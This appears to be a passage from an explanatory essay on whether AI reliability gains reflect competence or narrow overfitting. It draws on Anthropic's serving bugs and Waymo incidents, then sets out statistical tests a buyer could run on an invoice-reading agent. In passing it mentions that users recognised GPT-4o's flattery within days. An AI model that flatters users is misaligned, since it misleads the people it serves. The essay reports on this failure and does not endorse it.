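An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug. Anthropic added it in December 2024 to handle a related problem with missing tokens. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but it had also been hiding a different cause. Tests before August could correctly show that the system worked, but it worked partly because of a patch whose full effect nobody understood.

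Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a small error may not change the final score. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed a problem.

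Simple averages would also have hidden the first bug. Suppose misrouting lowers success from 95% to 85% on affected requests. When 0.8% of requests are affected, average success falls by only 0.08 percentage points, and testers would need about 1.2 million cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. When 16% are affected, the average falls by 1.6 points, and about 3,300 cases per version are enough.

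Individual users could notice the problem sooner because the failures were concentrated among some of them. Once the system sent someone's request to the wrong kind of server, it tended to send that person's later requests there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one request misrouted. Most users got normal or nearly normal service, but some got a long run of poor answers.

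The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems addresses the assumption behind every benchmark score that the system tested is the same as the system in use.

### Were these failures overfitting?

Overfitting explains most of these failures poorly. Anthropic's models had not lost any skill. The power cut exposed a shortage of human assistants, and the January school-bus incident began with a correct stop. In each case, a test of the model or the car alone could have been accurate without predicting how the complete service would perform.

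The freeway incidents are better evidence of a gap in competence. The cars could drive safely in a wide range of conditions, but they repeatedly misjudged closed lanes, even after Waymo had worked on that problem. A person who understands what a row of cones means can usually apply that understanding to a new arrangement. The original school-bus fault is harder to classify. The cars detected the bus and stopped for it, so they had much of the necessary skill, but another part of the software overrode the correct response.

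Several of the inputs, such as school buses, dark traffic lights and roadworks, were common, and engineers had planned for them. But they had not tested all the relevant combinations, such as a stopped bus with a new prediction method, or thousands of dark traffic lights with a limited number of assistants. Even a long list of unusual cases can miss such failures, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the list.

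The cases also differ in how quickly the failure became visible. Many users could recognise GPT-4o's flattery within days. In Austin, cameras on a school bus's stop arms recorded each passing car for investigators. Anthropic's users could see that some answers were poor, but not which server had produced them. A fault that leaves no clear sign may last much longer, and its developer may keep counting the affected cases as successes.

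Complaints and expert impressions were useful in the two language-model cases because they did not depend on the companies' existing metrics. But they are poor substitutes for measurement, because users also complain when a model has not changed, and a vivid example can make a rare fault look common. They are mainly useful for suggesting what to measure next.

### What postmortems can and cannot prove

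A postmortem can show that a system passed its checks and then failed, and often why it failed. If the same failure recurs even once, the correction was incomplete. But postmortems alone can't show how often tuning works, because companies seldom write one about a correction that succeeded.

Suppose one company makes 200 corrections and four fail badly enough to produce a public report, a rate of 2%. Another company makes five corrections and also has four public failures, a rate of 80%. Someone who reads only the eight reports sees four failures at each company, but can't tell how many corrections worked or failed unnoticed.

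Whether a failure becomes public depends on reporting laws and on whether users notice it, as well as on its severity. American law requires vehicle makers to report safety defects, and regulators can demand more information, so there is an unusually detailed public record of Waymo's failures. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts after many users had noticed a problem. Other AI companies may have had similar failures and said nothing. A company may have more postmortems because it investigates more carefully or discloses more, rather than because its products are less reliable.

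A company's explanation of a failure can also be incomplete. The company has the best access to the software and logs, but it benefits from presenting the problem as specific and solved. Waymo's account of the first school-bus fault was precise and plausible, but later violations showed that its cars could pass a stopped bus for other reasons. It took reports from the school district and federal investigators to reveal this.

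Waymo's record includes miles driven as well as crashes, so it provides a crash rate, which a collection of failure reports alone can't. It shows that the service as a whole has caused far fewer injuries than the human benchmark would predict, despite the known faults. But the record combines many software releases, so it can't show which changes made the cars better or worse.

Waymo says it combines the releases because smaller groups contain too few crashes for a reliable comparison. The cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a release in use for two months would cover about 33 million miles and have about 22 injury crashes at the overall rate. If the release made such crashes 20% more common, the expected number would rise to about 27, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

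## Which observations would tell competence from narrow overfitting?

Buyers have to choose a system before using it, so postmortems come too late for them. They need tests whose results would differ depending on whether a vendor's last gains in reliability came from competence or from overfitting.

Suppose a company is considering an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the supplier, total, tax and due date into its accounts. The vendor has tuned the agent from 95% to 99.5% accuracy on its own 2,000 test invoices, so the agent now gets 10 wrong instead of 100. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate, by Wilson's method, is 0.3% to 0.9%. That interval accounts for chance in which invoices the vendor collected, but it applies to the company only if the company's invoices resemble the vendor's.

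### Does competence have to reach beyond the stated domain?

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers often neglect this difference when they compare people with machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they probably drop things because of poor motor control. Systems can also perform similarly for different reasons.

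A competent invoice agent might still perform badly if it reads a total of £1,250.40 correctly but loses the pence because the accounting software accepts only whole pounds. Another agent might get every total right without that competence, by copying whatever number is in the bottom right corner of the page.

Firestone is concerned with inner knowledge, which a buyer can't observe directly. A more practical version of this view is about what the agent would do in conditions that could easily have arisen. The agent's answer should change when the total changes, and stay the same when the total moves to the other side of the page. The agent that copies the corner fails the second check, even if every invoice in the test has its total there. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly defines a capability as requiring average performance that stays well above a baseline and survives minor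 changes to the questions and prompts.

The difficulty with this view is deciding which conditions could easily have arisen. If the list of such conditions has no limit, no AI system or human bookkeeper is competent.

On the other view, a system is competent if it works throughout a domain stated in advance. European law treats driverless vehicles this way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", such as certain places, weather and times of day. Regulators judge the system's ability to drive in that domain. The manufacturer sets the boundaries, but the vehicle has to recognise them, anticipate crossing them and stop safely when it reaches them.

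The two views lead to different predictions when the inputs change over time. Invoices change constantly because a new supplier usually brings a new layout. According to *CloudScan* (2017), which describes an early invoice-reading system, a layout is typically unique to each sender.

The vendor might define the agent's domain as the 40 layouts in its test, which cover 90% of the company's invoices. If 2% of the invoices on those layouts switch to new layouts each month, the original 40 cover only 71% after a year. If the agent passes every unfamiliar layout to a clerk, it stays 99.5% reliable on the rest, but the clerks' share of the work rises from 10% to 29%. If it doesn't notice that a layout is unfamiliar, it processes that 29% itself, without any evidence that it can read those invoices.

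On the second view, the agent that declines invoices with unfamiliar layouts is still competent after a year, although it handles a shrinking share of them. On the first view, it was never competent at reading invoices, since a supplier could easily have changed its layout. But if the vendor defines the domain as "printed invoices in English", the two views nearly agree, because that domain already includes layouts nobody has designed yet. So much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the domain. A buyer whose suppliers keep changing their layouts needs an agent that can either read new layouts or reliably recognise them as new.

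A useful description of the domain also includes how often things are expected to occur and which rare elements are in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops, as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) recommends. Without these details, a vendor can dismiss any embarrassing failure as outside the domain.

Regulators have also added standards that don't depend on the manufacturer's own description. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules, adopted in June 2026, require driverless systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor the systems continuously after deployment. However, proposed wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and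 lets manufacturers explain how they apply it. For invoices, a comparable standard would be the performance of a careful clerk given the same documents.

### Drawing invoices from live use

The most direct test is to have an outside party draw invoices at random from everything the company receives, including documents that the vendor's software would normally reject. The draw should happen after the vendor has frozen the agent, so that nobody can tune it to those invoices. Two clerks enter each invoice without seeing the agent's answer, and a third settles any differences.

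The tester then runs the old and new versions on the same 2,000 invoices. The company's invoices are slightly harder than the vendor's, so the old version fails on 6% instead of 5%. The new version's result depends on what the tuning achieved:

| Version | Wrong out of 2,000 | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 120 | 6.0% (5.0–7.1%) |
| New version, if the gain is competence | 14 | 0.7% (0.4–1.2%) |
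| New version, if it is a mixture | 50 | 2.5% (1.9–3.3%) |
| New version, if it is overfitting | 110 | 5.5% (4.6–6.6%) |

With 14 errors, the buyer can accept that the vendor's claim roughly holds for its own invoices. With 50 errors, the tuning has removed more than half of the failures, but the agent is still only about 97.5% reliable. A company with 10,000 invoices a month would see about 250 errors instead of the advertised 50. With 110 errors, the company would get almost nothing from the upgrade.

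Clerks' mistakes can distort these figures as a faulty answer key does, so someone should recheck each case where the agent and the clerks disagree, preferably without knowing which answer is the agent's.

A random sample also provides little evidence about rare cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares them to lottery grand prizes, which exist but probably won't appear among a million tickets. Many driving situations are individually rare but common in total.

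The same can be true of invoices. Suppose there are 100 unusual kinds, each making up one invoice in 5,000. Together they are 2% of the company's invoices, so a sample of 2,000 will contain about 40 unusual invoices, but it will miss about 67 of the 100 kinds. The sample's overall failure rate is still a fair estimate for the month it was drawn from, but it doesn't show which of the missing kinds the agent can handle.

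The result can also be accurate for the agent's current work but misleading about its competence. If most of the company's suppliers happen to use the vendor's 40 layouts, an overfitted agent could make only 14 errors. The buyer would discover the overfitting when the suppliers changed their layouts.

### Altering the invoices step by step

A tester can create that change deliberately by altering 1,000 of the vendor's own test invoices in increasingly large steps. The smallest step is a new font and a poorer scan. The next rearranges the page and renames fields, so that "Total due" becomes "Balance payable". The largest changes the content, for example by adding a deposit the customer has already paid. A program recalculates the correct answers.

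The old version has to take the same test, to allow for alterations that make the invoices harder for any system. In this example, tuning by overfitting has taught the agent the vendor's layouts and little else. The table gives failure rates with 95% intervals:

| Alteration | Old version | New, if competence | New, if a mixture | New, if overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% (3.8–6.5%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) |
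| Font and scan | 6.0% (4.7–7.6%) | 0.8% (0.4–1.6%) | 0.8% (0.4–1.6%) | 0.8% (0.4–1.6%) |
| Layout and field names | 9.0% (7.4–10.9%) | 1.2% (0.7–2.1%) | 4.0% (3.0–5.4%) | 8.4% (6.8–10.3%) |
| Unusual content | 15.0% (12.9–17.3%) | 2.5% (1.7–3.7%) | 9.5% (7.8–11.5%) | 14.6% (12.5–16.9%) |

A tester who changed only the font would find a large gain over the old version in all three cases. Changing the layout produces different results in each case and shows the buyer what the agent depends on. A competent agent still gets worse as the invoices become harder, but it keeps most of its lead over the old version. The mixed agent keeps about half of its lead when the layout changes and less when the content changes.

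Invoice-reading software can overfit to layouts. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an older machine-learning method had 91.86% precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) on layouts from its training data but 67.20% on an unfamiliar one. General language models, given examples from one family of layouts, worked well on structurally different ones. The two methods faced different unfamiliar layouts, so the comparison isn't exact. But the results suggest that an agent built on a general language model starts with an advantage on new layouts, although heavy tuning to one set of invoices could still narrow its skill.

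Tests on altered inputs are misleading if the alterations are unrealistic. A program that alters invoices may leave a visible gap where it moved a total, or put the due date before the invoice date, and the agent may then fail because the document makes no sense. Testers should therefore have clerks process a sample of the altered invoices. If the clerks also struggle, the invoices are flawed.

A good result can also mislead, because testers can only make changes they think of. Koopman notes that a difficult case may be an unfamiliar combination of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole may be a construction worker directing traffic. Similarly, an agent might handle credit notes, foreign currencies and split tax rates separately but fail on a credit note in a foreign currency with two tax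 rates.

Targeted tests nevertheless seem to provide information that an average score lacks. In an exploratory experiment, *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) tested eight abilities of models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The results helped predict accuracy on other kinds of text. For a few abilities, though, models that scored better did worse on those other texts, so a buyer shouldn't rely on any single test.

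### Withholding some kinds of failure

Live samples and altered invoices test the finished agent. Because new kinds of failure will keep appearing, a buyer may also want to know whether the vendor's way of fixing known failures helps the agent avoid other kinds. A tester can find out by letting the vendor fix some kinds of failure, keeping others secret, and checking whether the secret kinds also become less common.

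The tester sorts the old version's failures into eight kinds, such as handwritten corrections, deposits and credit notes, and withholds four kinds at random. The vendor tunes the old version in its usual way on examples of the other four. The tester then runs both the tuned version and the old one on 400 new invoices, 100 from each withheld kind. The old version is included because some of its original failures may have been bad luck.

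Suppose the old version fails on 240 of the 400, or 60% (55–65%). If the tuning improves competence, the new version might fail on 40, or 10% (7–13%). If the tuning only fixes the known failures, it might fail on 232, or 58% (53–63%). If the tuning does some of both, it might fail on 140, or 35% (30–40%). In all three cases, the new version could have the same near-perfect score on the repaired kinds.

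An average failure rate of 35% could also come from two withheld kinds at 10% and two still at 60%, so the buyer should ask for the results for each kind. The intervals describe these four kinds, and four is a small sample for predicting the failure rate on a new kind that nobody has thought of.

Failure on a withheld kind does not always mean overfitting. Learning to read handwriting does little to help with converting currencies, and a good clerk might also have to learn them separately. The test is more informative when the withheld and repaired kinds require the same skill. For example, an agent that has learned to subtract deposits should find it easier to subtract credit notes. But if the kinds are too alike, the vendor's examples will effectively cover the withheld ones too.

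Researchers use the same idea to test whether models can handle unfamiliar kinds of data. For *DocReader*, another invoice-reading system, the developers removed every supplier in the test from the training data. *DocReader* (2021) describes the test, which had 1,172 documents from 12 countries, as a stringent but realistic measure of generalisation. The test uses layouts that the system hasn't seen, but not necessarily new types of content, so a system could pass it and still mishandle deposits.

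Data is withheld only if nobody uses it to choose the final model. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared test with seven datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects. They compared nine training methods under three rules for choosing the final model, and argued that a method without such a rule is incomplete.

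*SAND-mask* (2021) explains the three rules for choosing a model. Developers can pick the version that does best on held-out examples from the training domains. They can leave out each training domain in turn, train on the others and test the model on the one left out. Or they can use examples from the test domain, which researchers call the oracle because real developers would not have them. An invoice vendor that tried twenty versions and submitted whichever did best on the secret kinds of invoice would be using the oracle. It should instead choose a version by leaving out each of its four known kinds in turn, then submit only that version.

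Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that careful ordinary training performed as well as special methods designed for unfamiliar domains. Earlier comparisons had used inconsistent conditions. This is a reason to set up the old method in the invoice test as carefully as the new one. Otherwise, a vendor could credit its special tuning with a gain that came from better settings.

The main practical obstacle is that the vendor has already seen all 100 failures. Even if it restarts from the old version, its engineers will remember what they learned and may add a rule for credit notes without being given any examples. The buyer can avoid this by withholding new kinds of failure that turn up in live use.

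### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

All these tests are expensive because they take clerks' time. But companies usually have plenty of invoices without checked answers, and they can cheaply run several systems on them and count how often the systems agree.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to turn agreement into an estimate of accuracy. They studied hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks with shifted data. Where accuracy on the original and shifted data followed a straight line on the probit scale, agreement between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

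probit(accuracy on new data) = a × probit(accuracy on old data) + b

probit(agreement on new data) = a × probit(agreement on old data) + b

A tester can fit the second line without knowing the correct answers, then use its a and b in the first. The tester can also check whether to trust the result, because where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement didn't either. On the tumour images from a new hospital, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement, so a tester who saw the poor fit in agreement would have had reason not to trust the estimate.

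Suppose the buyer runs several other invoice readers, and two of them agree with each other on 96.0% of the vendor's invoices and 95.1% of live ones. In probits, those rates are 1.75 and 1.65, a drop of 0.1. If every other pair shows the same drop in probits, the slope a is 1 and the intercept b is −0.1. The new agent's score of 99.5% on the vendor's invoices is a probit of 2.58, so its estimated probit on live invoices is 2.48, or 99.3%.

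The buyer would get the same 99.3% whether the agent was competent, overfitted or a mixture of the two. The calculation uses the agent's score on the vendor's test and assumes that the agent follows the same line as the other systems, but an overfitted agent would fall well below that line. The buyer therefore can't use this simple form of the method to tell competence from overfitting.

Baek and colleagues' more elaborate version also uses how often the system being tested agrees with the others on the new data. For example, suppose a comparison reader is right on 94% of live invoices, its failures are independent of the agent's, and the two never make the same mistake. On 20,000 live invoices, they would agree on 93.3% (93.0–93.7%) if the agent's gain is competence, 91.7% (91.3–92.0%) if it is a mixture, and 88.8% (88.4–89.3%) if it is overfitting.

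The narrow intervals are misleading because AI systems often share failures. If the comparison reader repeats every mistake the overfitted agent makes, the two will agree on 99.5% of live invoices even though the agent is wrong on 5.5%.

Language models can also agree with each other much more than with experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared models that judged which of two replies to hate speech was more coherent. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but 0.21 with the experts. The gap should be smaller for invoices, because an invoice's correct total is less open to interpretation than a reply's coherence.

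The estimates are also too rough to confirm the last half-point of reliability. Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 0.27 to 3.93 percentage points on the eight datasets where the line held, and by about 5 points on the two where it didn't. Even an average error of one point is twice the agent's advertised failure rate. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, although *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found the same pattern in language models fine-tuned to answer questions.

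Agreement is more useful for deciding which invoices clerks should check. In the overfitting case with independent failures, the two readers would disagree on about 2,200 of the 20,000 invoices, and nearly all of the agent's errors would be among them. Clerks should also check a random sample of the invoices on which the readers agree, to find mistakes that both readers made.

### What should the buyer conclude?

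If the company can run only one test, it should try both versions on a random sample of live invoices. This measures the failure rate it would currently get from each, whatever the cause. An agent that makes 50 errors in 2,000 may still be worth buying if it is priced as a 97.5% reliable system and the company has enough clerks to correct its mistakes.

The altered invoices matter most when the agent does well on live ones. An agent that makes 14 errors on live invoices but returns to the old version's failure rate when layouts change is suited to the company's current suppliers. If those suppliers rarely change, it could be a sensible purchase on a short contract, with a dependable way to hand off unfamiliar layouts. A company that adds suppliers every week would do better to look for another agent, even if this one has the best score today.

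If the agent instead does poorly on live invoices but well on altered ones, that suggests the live invoices contain a difficulty missing from both the vendor's test and the alterations. The buyer should read the failed cases before calling the result overfitting. The agent may lack a skill, or the company's scanner may be cutting off the bottom of the page, in which case the company needs a better scanner rather than more training for the agent.

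If the agent also improves on the withheld kinds of failure, the company has a reason to trust the vendor with future repairs, which matters most if it expects to use the agent for years. If the agent barely improves on them, the company should expect to report each new kind of failure and wait for a patch. Koopman warns that extra training may not fix even the failure it was meant for, so the company should also test each patch on new examples of that failure.

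Because of drift, a good result does not stay valid, so the company could have clerks check 300 random invoices each month and compare the agent's answers with another reader's on the rest. At a failure rate of 0.7%, the monthly sample would contain about two errors, and at 5.5% about 16. One month's sample would seldom reveal a rise from 0.7% to 1.4%, so the company would have to combine several months of results to detect it.
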